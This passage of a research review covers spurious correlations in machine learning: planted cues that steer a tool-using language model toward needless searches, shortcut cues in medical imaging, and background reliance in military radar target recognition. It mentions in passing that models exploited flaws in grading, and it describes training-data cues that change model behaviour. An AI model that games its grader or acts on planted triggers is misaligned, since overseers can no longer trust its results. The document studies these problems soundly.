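| Tag resembling a web-index entry | 2.7% and 22.6% | 0.9% and 40.1% |
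| Instruction on how to format the answer | 1.7% and 23.4% | 0.0% and 9.5% |
| Tag reading "REFERENCE" | 1.8% and 9.5% | 1.2% and 21.3% |

Models trained without a cue searched on fewer than 4% of these problems in every condition. The harm was sometimes visible. Accuracy on school problems was 81.6% with the formatting instruction and 93.4% without it.

Code-related cues attached to the mathematics problems had hardly any effect on how often the model ran code for factual questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that this difference arose because a cue becomes linked to a tool only once the model has learned to use the tool well. During training, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but barely changed on mathematics. The explanation is plausible, since a model that gains no reward from a tool has no success to associate with the cue. But the evidence is a comparison of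 two tools, which also differ in other ways.

The cue's meaning also mattered. When the researchers attached code-related cues to the factual questions instead, searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 percentage points.

The effect depended on how consistently the formatting instruction accompanied factual questions. On hard problems, the instruction raised searches by 21.7 points at 100% consistency, by about 12 points at 80% or 90%, and by almost nothing at 70% or below. Yang and colleagues see a possible threshold at about 80%. The linear example would predict a more gradual decline, and with only one training run at each level, it is hard to tell a threshold from chance.

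### Do more data, larger models or broader pretraining help?

Developers often hope that scale will solve the problem. Whether it does depends on which mechanism is responsible.

More data from the same source won't change the weights in the linear example, because they depend on the share of exceptions, not the number of examples. But if the false cue agreed with the label 75% of the time instead of 95%, its weight would be about 0.27 instead of 0.74, and at 50% it would be zero. More data can help when the model is memorising exceptions. Puli and colleagues' proof requires the noise numbers to greatly outnumber the exceptions, so it stops applying if there are many more exceptions and the input stays the same size. More data from the same source still won't help if the false cue adds real information in that source, as colour does in the digit test.

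Larger models help if the training data are balanced. Sagawa and colleagues discarded hair-colour pictures until every group was the same size, which left 3.4% of the pictures. Larger networks then did better in the worst group as well as on average, and a large one misclassified 15.1% of its worst group, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the pictures. On unbalanced data, increasing model size does not solve the problem, and the memorisation results and Hermann and colleagues' tests of depth suggest that it can make it worse.

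Broader pretraining, in which a model learns from a large general collection before its specific task, should help if it makes the true cue easier to extract or shows the false cue in many combinations. D'Amour and colleagues tested a classifier pretrained on about 300 million images. It correctly classified 52.0% of photographs showing objects in unusual positions and settings, about twice the ordinary classifier's 25.9%. But copies fine-tuned with different seeds still disagreed on 25% of these photographs, compared with 9% of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. Pretraining had improved the models' accuracy without determining which rule they learned. In military radar, one foundation model, a large pretrained model meant for many uses, relied more on the background.

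Language models with very broad pretraining can still learn a planted cue from a little further training. The tool-using model, which had 7 billion parameters, learned one in 30 training steps on 1,000 questions. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on restaurant reviews in which a mention of "ambiance" went with certain ratings. They then tried seven methods of training a model to agree with itself, most of which use its own answers as new training data. A model that consistently relies on a false cue already agrees with itself, and these methods had almost no overall effect on the spurious correlations, though they generally reduced some other faults, such as exploiting flaws in the grading.

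Pretraining may make some false cues easier to learn. A tag resembling a web-index entry led to many more unnecessary searches than a code-related tag did, probably because the model already associated web indexes with searching. Broader knowledge gives a model more such associations, including ones that an application's developer would never think to test.

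## Documented cases in medical imaging

Medical images already contain spurious cues, whereas in many of the experiments on training, researchers planted the cues themselves. Medicine has the best-documented cases because researchers can test a model trained at one hospital on patients from another.

The evidence in these cases can support three claims, each stronger than the last. A model may be able to detect a cue, such as which scanner took an X-ray. A model trained to find a disease may rely on the cue, so that its predictions change when the cue changes. And this reliance may have harmed patients. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next. The recognition of race in X-rays supports only the first. The five main studies below all give evidence of reliance, some of it much stronger than the rest, but none measured harm to patients.

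### Pneumonia, hip fractures and COVID-19

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Its AUC for pneumonia was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third source in Indiana. The hidden cue was the hospital an X-ray came from, since pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2% of those from the NIH. A separate network could identify either source more than 99.9% of the time. The metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right helped reveal the source, but most parts of an image were enough on their own to identify it.

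Zech and colleagues calculated that a rule based only on the patient's hospital has an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In nearly three-quarters of these pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. In about a quarter, both came from the same hospital, and the rule produces a tie, which counts as half. When the researchers tested their network on one hospital at a time, so that the hospital couldn't help distinguish patients, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

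The hospitals differed in other ways too, so the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When 5% of the training patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence that the network relied on which hospital an X-ray came from, although the Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 X-rays in that collection showed pneumonia.

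Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, looked for a wider range of cues in 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai system alone. Their models identified the scanner with an AUC of 1.00. They also predicted, less reliably, whether a doctor had marked the X-ray order as a priority (0.79) and whether the hip was fractured (0.78). To find out how much of the fracture prediction was based on the bone itself, the researchers kept the test X-rays that showed fractures and compared them with X-rays from increasingly similar patients without fractures.

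| How the researchers chose the comparison X-rays | AUC for fracture |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body-mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, department and other details of care | 0.52 |

The last score is no better than guessing. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) wrongly cites this study as a case of scanner identity predicting fractures with perfect accuracy. The perfect score was for identifying the scanner, which does not show that the model relied on the scanner to predict fractures.

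This fracture model was unusually likely to depend on the scanner. To save time, the researchers had reduced each X-ray to ten numbers before the final stage of training, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. They also ran the matching test on a much stronger model from Adelaide, whose AUC stayed at 0.99. That model used close-ups of the hip joint, kept far more detail and had about twice as many training examples. The test was less severe because the Adelaide records contained fewer details to match on, but the result suggests that a better model for the same task can avoid the problem.

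Many groups building early COVID-19 models took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt models of this kind for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). They had to do this because researchers usually published directions for building their models rather than the trained models, as DeGrave explains in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* (Physics World).

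The rebuilt models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left-or-right markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. The model's odds of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient rose about a millionfold. Only 4 of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised the odds as much. This is direct evidence that the model relied on the markers, though it comes from a single pair of images.

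Other groups found similar failures. In *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021), three models with AUCs above 0.93 on COVIDx, a public collection of chest X-rays, did much worse on outside data. *Deep learning-based COVID-19 pneumonia classification using chest CT images* (2021) reports AUCs close to 0.5 for models tested on scans from a different dataset. According to *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, sharpness and contrast could separate infected from uninfected patients in COVIDx, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

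The model in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) performed almost as well on outside data as in its internal test, with an AUC of 0.82 internally and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside collections. Steady scores like these are reassuring, but they don't prove that a model avoids spurious correlations. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can still recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals. If more men than women have the disease at every hospital, a model that relies on sex will keep some of its accuracy at new ones.

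### Two scanners of the same model

In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) used four scanners of one model, the MSOT Acuity Echo, to test whether a hospital group could avoid these problems by buying identical equipment. Photoacoustic imaging sends short laser pulses into the body. Tissue absorbs the light, warms very slightly and gives off ultrasound, which the scanner turns into a picture. Blood absorbs light differently depending on how much oxygen it contains, so the pictures can help diagnose peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the blood supply to the legs.

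When tested in a water bath, three of the scanners differed in laser energy, sensor noise and the signal from the membrane that covers the probe. The images of people came from two scanners that hospital staff in Erlangen, Germany, had used on the calves of 142 healthy volunteers and 153 patients. One of these scanners had four broken sensors and added ring-shaped noise to its images. On the other, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early.

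Bender and colleagues corrected the faults they could see. They realigned the early sensors, filled in the broken ones from their neighbours, reduced the ring-shaped noise, averaged eight frames at a time, and shifted the images so that the skin was always at the same depth. On a scale from 0 to 1, the statistical dependence between the images and the scanner fell from 0.440 to 0.189. The dependence between the images and the disease was only 0.043, so even the corrected images were more strongly related to the scanner than to the disease.

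A network trained to identify the scanner from the corrected images had an AUC of 1.0. Even from a patch of tissue three millimetres square, its AUC was 0.98 with all six wavelengths of light and 0.74 with one.

To test whether classifiers relied on the scanner, the researchers trained them to detect the disease. Each training set had 48 patients and 48 healthy people, with half of the 96 from each scanner. The researchers varied only the number of patients from each scanner, and measured the correlation between disease and scanner with the phi coefficient. At a correlation of −0.5, 36 of the 48 patients came from one scanner and 36 of the 48 healthy people came from the other.

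The classifier trained on these data did well when the test data had the same correlation or a stronger one. Its AUC fell steadily as the correlation weakened and then reversed. It diagnosed the disease too often on one scanner and too rarely on the other. A classifier trained on data without the correlation performed about equally well on all the test sets.

Some arithmetic helps to explain why the classifier used the scanner. Consider a rule that calls everyone on one scanner ill and everyone on the other healthy. Let φ be the correlation between scanner and disease, counted as positive when it runs in the direction the rule assumes. With equal numbers of patients and healthy people, and of people on each scanner,

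share of patients detected = share of healthy people cleared = (1 + φ)/2

For a yes-or-no rule like this one, the AUC is the average of the two shares, so it also equals (1 + φ)/2, which is 0.75 at φ = 0.5. The real signs of the disease were hard to detect and gave an AUC of only about 0.77, so the scanner was almost as informative and much easier to detect. If the correlation reverses to −0.5, the rule's AUC falls to 0.25, which is worse than guessing.

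When the correlation in training was perfect, the classifiers behaved like this rule. On a balanced test set, they detected every patient on one scanner and none on the other. The early COVID-19 collections had the same fault, though few researchers would knowingly collect such data. But the bias was also evident at a correlation of 0.25, which here means that 30 of the 48 patients came from one scanner, rather than the 24 in a balanced set. A study in several hospitals could easily be that unbalanced if one of them treats sicker patients.

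The training sets differed only in how scanner and disease were paired, so this is some of the strongest evidence in medical imaging that a model relied on a spurious correlation. But the two scanners were different versions of the same scanner model, so part of the fingerprint may come from the version rather than the individual machine. The researchers also created the correlations by choosing whose images to include, and did not find them in a classifier that doctors were using.

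### Instruments and lighting in surgical video

*Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Protserov, Repalo and colleagues, 2026) examines a model meant to guide surgeons during keyhole gallbladder removal. The model shades the video to show where cutting is safe and where it is dangerous. Experienced surgeons mostly keep their instruments in the safe area and point the light there, so in almost any recording of an operation, the positions of the instruments and the light are correlated with the label "safe".

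The researchers looked for pairs of video frames in which an instrument had moved but the background had hardly changed, so the model's shading should have stayed almost the same. On a scale where 1 means identical shading, the average was 0.87, and in the worst of 23 video clips it was 0.67. The researchers also brightened spots inside the area the model had marked as safe. On average, this changed 5% of the pixels marked "dangerous" to "safe".

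The researchers then trained new versions of the model on altered images. Pasting two pictures of instruments at random positions in each training image raised the average consistency to 0.91 and the worst to 0.77. When they added random bright spots, the share of pixels that turned from "dangerous" to "safe" fell to 1.5%. Black instrument-shaped patches made almost no difference, so the improvement came from weakening the link between real instruments and safe tissue, not just from covering parts of the image.

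Accuracy on the ordinary test set hardly changed, even though the images came from 136 institutions in 37 countries. Surgeons at all of them aim their instruments at safe tissue, so a model that relied on the instruments would have scored well at another hospital too.

If a trainee moves an instrument towards tissue that must not be cut, the area the model marks as safe may spread towards that tissue too. Protserov and colleagues expect such errors to be most common with inexperienced surgeons, but they have not yet tested the model on operations by this group.

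### Whether patients have been harmed

All five studies used existing images or recordings, and none followed patients whose doctors had acted on a model's advice. The surgical work comes closest to practice, because Protserov and colleagues report having earlier deployed an optimised model for the same task. For COVID-19, much of the harm may have been wasted effort. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review that found a lack of clinically viable models a year into the pandemic, and calls shortcut learning a major reason.

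A doctor who doesn't know that a model has already used a patient's age or recent fall may count that evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's output with the patient data as if the two were independent. The AUC for fractures was 0.84, lower than the 0.86 for a model that accounted for the overlap but higher than the 0.79 for the patient data alone.

There is less evidence about approved products. Badgeley and colleagues mention OsteoDetect, a fracture detector cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to an FDA letter, it raised X-ray readers' AUC from 0.84 to 0.89. From the product's description, the researchers infer that it was trained on images with the fracture itself marked, which should make it less likely to rely on cues such as the scanner. They did not test it for hidden cues, and an average benefit doesn't rule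 out errors at particular hospitals.

Harm of this kind would also be hard to recognise. If a model misses a case of pneumonia because the X-ray came from a ward where pneumonia is rare, the patient's record will show an ordinary missed diagnosis. To trace the error to the cue, someone would need to keep the model's output and run the same image again with the cue changed. Experiments in which biased models mislead clinicians come closer to measuring harm, but they can't show how often patients are harmed. The absence of measured harm in these five studies is therefore weak evidence that approved products are safe.

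### Testing and retraining at each hospital

One reply is that a hospital doesn't need a model that works everywhere. It can test the model on its own patients and retrain it on its own records, so that a cue such as the scanner means the same thing in use as in training. This would prevent some of the failures above, since many appeared when a model was used at a new hospital.

Zech and colleagues looked for such cues within a single hospital system, Mount Sinai, where a network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they later inspected the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department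 (32.8%). This cue could have had little effect, however, because most of the X-rays came from the wards, and a rule based only on the department would have predicted pneumonia with an AUC of about 0.51.

The hip-fracture model is a better counterexample, because it would have passed an ordinary local test even though it was not detecting fractures. Badgeley and colleagues trained and tested it within one health system, where its AUC of 0.78 suggested a modest but real ability to detect them. Details of care alone, such as the scanner and the department, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89.

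Conditions in one hospital also change over time. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 model had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution, collected over a different but overlapping period. Bender and colleagues note that sensors wear out and software changes even on a single scanner. If a study scans its healthy volunteers first and its patients later, a model can use signs of wear as a cue for the disease.

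Retraining on local records can't remove a cue that accompanies the disease in every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so X-rays labeled "collapsed lung" often show one. As Zech and colleagues point out, a model might learn to detect the drain and then miss patients who have not yet been treated, who most need a diagnosis. It could still score well at many hospitals, because their X-rays would also show drains.

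Retraining did work when researchers changed the relation between the cue and the label. Bender and colleagues' classifier treated both scanners alike once each scanner contributed equal numbers of patients and healthy people, and retraining on images with pasted instruments made the surgical model more consistent. In both studies the researchers already knew which cue to address. A hospital that doesn't know can at least compare a model's results by scanner, department and earlier treatment, and repeat the comparison when any of these change. This requires many patients, because with 39 cases of pneumonia, as in the Indiana collection, most of the groups would be too small to reveal anything.

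## Documented cases in military target recognition

The best-known military example of a spurious correlation probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs of woods. The network classified held-out photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it on new ones. Somebody then noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Radar images provide much better evidence of spurious correlations, because researchers have hidden the vehicle in them and found that a network can often still identify it.

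### The tank story

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story from several decades that differ in almost every detail. In the 1992 version by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud. Later versions often reversed the weather. In 2011, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that somebody had developed two rolls of film differently. In a 2012 textbook, the cause was the angle of the shadows, because the army had used the range in the morning and the photographer had returned after lunch to photograph it empty. In other versions, the network had to tell American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood ones. A 2002 lecture moved the story to the 1991 Gulf War, with robot tanks that shot at everything or nothing.

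The versions of this tank story that cite a source cite a fairly recent retelling, such as the Dreyfus brothers' paper, which cites no source itself. Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Detecting Tanks* (2015) points out that the paper called the story a "legend", while Hubert Dreyfus's book, published the same year as the paper, told it in nearly the same words without that qualification.

Two events in the 1960s may be the source of the story. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in a 2013 email that he had once heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks. He had suggested at the talk that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones, but he did not say in the email that anyone checked. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and his colleagues at Philco-Ford were building a tank detector for aerial photographs, and Kanal later wrote that it worked well enough for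 the Army to classify the final reports. According to an early project report, one processing step removed overall brightness, so this detector was unlikely to have learned the weather. It is only a guess that Fredkin heard a talk about this project.

An army's network may still have learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks, since such a failure could have stayed secret. But a story without named researchers, data or a date can't support a claim about how networks behave, so it shouldn't be cited as a finding. The AI Incident Database's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* nevertheless lists it as an incident, "Image Classification of Battle Tanks", with an extract from Branwen's essay as a report.

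Branwen also argues that this particular failure is unlikely with modern methods, because developers usually standardise the brightness of pictures, alter them at random during training, and start from a network pretrained on many other photographs. Branwen accepts that biased datasets exist but suggests that the story exaggerates the problem. The radar experiments are a useful test of that view because some of them used these precautions.

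### Radar images and the MSTAR benchmark

A synthetic aperture radar on an aircraft or satellite sends out microwaves and records the echoes as it moves. A computer combines echoes from many positions into one image, about as detailed as a much longer antenna would produce. The method works at night and in bad weather, which makes it attractive to armed forces.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divide a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) image of a vehicle into three regions: the vehicle itself, which appears as a cluster of bright points; the dark shadow behind it, where it blocked the microwaves; and the surrounding ground, which specialists call clutter. According to Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, an untrained person can't tell different vehicles apart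 in these images. Looking at the images is therefore a poor way to find out what a network has used to classify them.

The standard test is MSTAR, a public collection of radar images that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA produced in the 1990s. It shows ten vehicles, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Researchers usually train on images taken at a depression angle of 17°, the radar's angle below the horizontal, and test on images taken at 15°. Modern networks score about 99%. More than half of the studies in this field still use MSTAR, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), although most of MSTAR's public images come from a single location.

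Shaya (2026) recounts in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004 and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005 showed that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting background clutter shared by the training and test images. They warned against assuming that MSTAR results would hold in real conditions. In *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020) still listed the shared background as a major flaw, noting that methods could score highly with no target in the picture. Many researchers had tried to avoid the problem by cropping the images, but their crops differed in size and often left some ground in view, which made the results hard to compare.

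Belloni and colleagues examined a network that was right 98% of the time on whole MSTAR images. When they blacked out parts of the test images without retraining the network, accuracy fell to 27% with the vehicle hidden and to 33% with only the ground hidden. The results varied widely between vehicles. The network recognised the BTR-70, an armoured personnel carrier, 70% of the time from the ground alone and 6% of the time from the vehicle alone. It recognised the ZSU-23-4, an anti-aircraft vehicle, 99% of the time from the vehicle alone.

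Some of these figures are hard to interpret because the training data contained no blacked-out images. The network classified 97% of the ZIL trucks correctly from the ground alone, but Belloni and colleagues suggest that it may have defaulted to "ZIL" when its confidence was low.

Li and colleagues used the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to calculate how much each region contributes. It is the average gain in score from revealing a region, taken over every order in which someone could reveal the three. Write g for the ground, t for the vehicle, s for the shadow, and v for the network's score with only the listed regions visible. Then the ground's contribution is

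φ_g = ⅓[v(g) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(g,t) − v(t)] + ⅙[v(g,s) − v(s)] + ⅓[v(g,t,s) − v(t,s)]

We can try this on Belloni and colleagues' accuracies, assuming that the network would get 10% on blank images:

φ_g = ⅓(23 − 10) + ⅙(65 − 34) + ⅙(27 − 16) + ⅓(98 − 33) = 33

The ground accounts for 33 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy between a blank image and a whole one, or more than a third. Li and colleagues measured the ground's share in eight networks, using the networks' internal scores instead of accuracy, and found that it ranged from 27% to 50%.

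They also found that part of the reason was the vehicle's brightness relative to the ground, which differed between vehicle types but was similar in the training and test images. All the vehicles stood on flat grassland, but the height, density and water content of the vegetation affect the echo. When the researchers randomised the relative brightness, the ground's share fell, but large networks still used its texture. Shaya notes that details of the original collection that might fully explain the correlation are not public.

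### Hiding the vehicle in a newer benchmark

Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. The new dataset covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. They report 194,324 images, though Shaya points out that this counts every image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

Shaya tested both collections with ConvNeXt-Small, a modern network pretrained on ordinary photographs. He standardised the contrast of every image and randomly flipped and shifted images during training, so his setup included the main precautions that Branwen lists. He trained separate networks on four kinds of input and used the same masking in training and testing, so that no network was tested on a kind of masking it hadn't been trained on.

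For the background-only test, he blacked out a square over the vehicle. The square was the same size in every image, so it couldn't reveal the size of the vehicle. For the vehicle-only test, he kept the square and blacked out everything else. In the mask-only test, the network saw where the square was but no radar image at all. This shows whether the vehicle's position in the frame gives away its type. (MSTAR doesn't need this test, because its vehicles are always in the centre.)

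| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Mask only | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | – | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes as in training | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the square hid everything except a border 16 pixels wide, and the network still identified the hidden vehicle nearly three-quarters of the time. Accuracy was almost the same with a smaller square, so the information isn't confined to the ground right beside the vehicle. The effect doesn't require a large pretrained network either. A small network that Shaya trained from scratch scored 61.8% from the same border and 39.9% from a border 8 pixels wide.

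On ATRNet-STAR, the mask-only score of 5.2% rules out the vehicle's position as the main explanation for the 63.3%. Shadows are another possible leak, because a shadow shows the vehicle's shape. At a depression angle of 15°, a truck 3 metres tall casts a shadow of 3/tan 15°, or about 11 metres, and part of it could extend beyond a square about 10 to 12 metres wide. But shadows probably added little, because they should also help on new scenes, where the background-only score was barely higher than the mask-only score.

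A more likely explanation is that the official test uses a random split, so many test images show the same vehicle on the same patch of ground as a training image, from a slightly different direction.

The background-only scores show that a network can detect the cue, but they don't show that a network trained on whole images relies on it. To test that, researchers have to change the ground in the images they give to a normally trained network. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) describes a test that replaces the ground in MSTAR test images with ground from elsewhere in the same radar survey. Shaya cites a study by Geng and colleagues in which swapping the ground cut accuracy to between 50% and 60%.

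### New scenes

ATRNet-STAR also has an official test in which networks train on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then have to recognise them around factories, in urban areas and in woodland. ConvNeXt's accuracy was 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% on images from the new scenes.

The network given only the vehicle did better on the new scenes, at 30.8%, than the network given the whole image. The whole-image network had the same information plus the ground, so the ground must have lowered its score, which is good evidence that the network relied on it. The background-only network fell from 75.6% to 6.9%, which confirms that what it had learned about the ground was almost useless elsewhere.

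Still, the background explains only a small part of the failure. The vehicle-only network also scored 94.7% on the training scenes and lost almost 64 percentage points on the new ones. Some of that loss may come from ground that was still in view. The square was 80 pixels wide and the typical box around a vehicle only 45, so more than two-thirds of the square's area was outside the box. Echoes that bounce between a vehicle and nearby objects may also change its appearance. Whatever the cause, cutting out the background would not make this network dependable in a new place.

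Researchers disagree about whether the background helps on the ordinary MSTAR test. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, report that two older networks did significantly better when shown only the vehicle, whereas Shaya's network did very slightly worse. Hiding the background may make little difference to a strong network's score on that test.

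### A network pretrained on radar images

ConvNeXt had learned from photographs before Shaya trained it on radar images. A network first trained on radar images might pay more attention to the vehicle, so Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a foundation model that had learned to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images.

SARATR-X got more information from the background than ConvNeXt did. With the vehicle hidden, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, 5.9 and 4.2 points higher than ConvNeXt. The two networks scored almost equally on whole images, so the usual test would not have revealed this difference. On the new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% with whole images and 26.1% with only the vehicle visible.

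Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does. Removing the ground improved performance on new scenes by 9.3 points for SARATR-X and 8.0 for ConvNeXt. This comparison is a better test of his conclusion than the background-only scores, and it is consistent with it, but the difference is small. Shaya suggests that filling in missing parts of radar images teaches a network a lot about the texture of terrain, though he did not test this. He also tested only one radar foundation model, trained in one way.

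### Changes in viewing angle

A network can also fail when a vehicle is photographed from an unfamiliar angle. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images from some depression angles and tested them on images from others, always with 230 training images per vehicle type. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. Networks trained on a single angle scored between 83% and 89% at that angle.

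Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help. A network trained only at 30° scored 71.0% when tested at 45°, while one trained at both 15° and 30° scored 63.9%, because half its images came from a less useful angle. The result might be different with many more images at every angle.

A vehicle's echoes and shadow really do change with the angle, so this loss of accuracy doesn't have to involve a spurious correlation. But a further experiment produced one. Shaya trained networks on images of 30 vehicle types at two angles and of the other 10 types at only one of them, then tested the networks at the angle where the 10 types were missing. With a gap of 45° between the angles, the networks correctly identified 9.0% of the images of those 10 types, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at the test angle. They assigned 89.5% of these images to one of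 the 30 types they had seen at that angle, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing.

The networks seem to have learned that any image from that viewing angle shows one of the 30 types. An army could easily create this pattern by accident if it had images of its own vehicles from every angle but images of an enemy's from only a few. The same networks were right 68.6% of the time on the 30 familiar types, so an overall score would partly conceal the problem.

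### The Air Force's missile detector

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program's first data came from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was confident that it was right 90% of the time.

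This is a clear case of distribution shift, but it doesn't show which cue the program relied on. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell from the account which change made the program perform worse. The program may have relied on something accidental in the first sensor's images, such as the ground. Or it may have relied on the outline of a missile seen from the side, which is a sensible cue but isn't visible from above. To find out, the testers would have had to change one thing at a time, for example by showing the same missile to the same sensor on different ground.

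The 25% is also hard to judge without knowing how many answers the program could choose from. If there were four equally common ones, 25% is no better than guessing. The overconfidence is easier to interpret, because a program learns how confident to be from its training data. If those data all come from one angle, it can't learn from them to be less confident at another. Simpson blamed the choice of training data, not the algorithm, and did not think the Air Force should give up on such programs.

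### What public tests can show about classified systems

Given these experiments, a manufacturer's high score on held-out images is weak evidence that its system recognises vehicles, whether or not the system is secret.

The experiments can't show that any particular military system relies on the ground. Its developers may have images from many more places. Shaya's networks used only the strength of the echo, while a military system might also use its phase and polarisation, or combine several sensors. Shaya notes that systems in use usually have the viewing angle and compare each image with a reference library. Any of these differences could make a military system more reliable than the public networks, but outsiders can't measure by how much.

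There is also reason to expect this problem in secret data. As the Defense One article points out, pedestrians are much easier to photograph from every angle than Chinese or Russian missiles. If most of an army's images of an enemy vehicle come from two or three bases, the ground at those bases will predict the vehicle, just as it does in MSTAR. The army could check its own images with Shaya's background-only and vehicle-only controls, which take just two extra training runs.

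Outsiders often can't check recognition methods, even when the images show only model vehicles. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* describes a collection of radar images of model military vehicles and says the shortage of public data makes recognition methods hard to evaluate. Balleri, Aouf and colleagues (2019) list the collection in a university archive as *Military Ground Targets Database (MGTD) for SAR ATR*. It is under permanent embargo, and researchers have to write to its owners for access.

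## How hidden reliance is found and removed, and how far this works

Existing methods are much better at checking whether a model relies on a suspected cue than at finding a cue nobody suspects. A developer who suspects that a radar network relies on the ground can hide the vehicle and measure what happens to the accuracy, but one who has never thought about the ground has no reason to run that test. Published successes can obscure this difference because researchers often test a method by planting a cue in the training data and then looking for it, which is easier when they know what they should find.

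### Adding the suspected cue and nothing else

An external test, on data from another source, can signal a problem even if nobody suspects a particular cue. But a drop in accuracy doesn't identify the cause, and a model may still rely on a shortcut when its accuracy holds steady, as the surgical videos illustrate.

Editing the input gives a clearer answer about one cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured reliance by adding a cue to pictures that lacked it. If f is the model, x a picture without the cue c, and j the category that c accompanied in training, their score is

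S = P(f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j)

Of the pictures that the model puts in other categories, S is the share that move to category j when someone adds the cue. The Ferrari picture that a model classified as a "horse" after Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted in the source tag would count towards S. Adebayo and colleagues treated a model as reliant if S was above 0.85, and as clean if S was below 0.1 for every category and cue they tested.

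Adding a disease to an X-ray is harder than pasting in a tag. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, used an image generator to add one finding, such as fluid around the lungs, to a real chest X-ray while keeping the rest of the patient's anatomy. They suspected that models trained to detect many diseases at once use signs of one disease as evidence for another. To test this, they took X-rays with no abnormal findings, made six edited versions of each, and ran four existing models on them.

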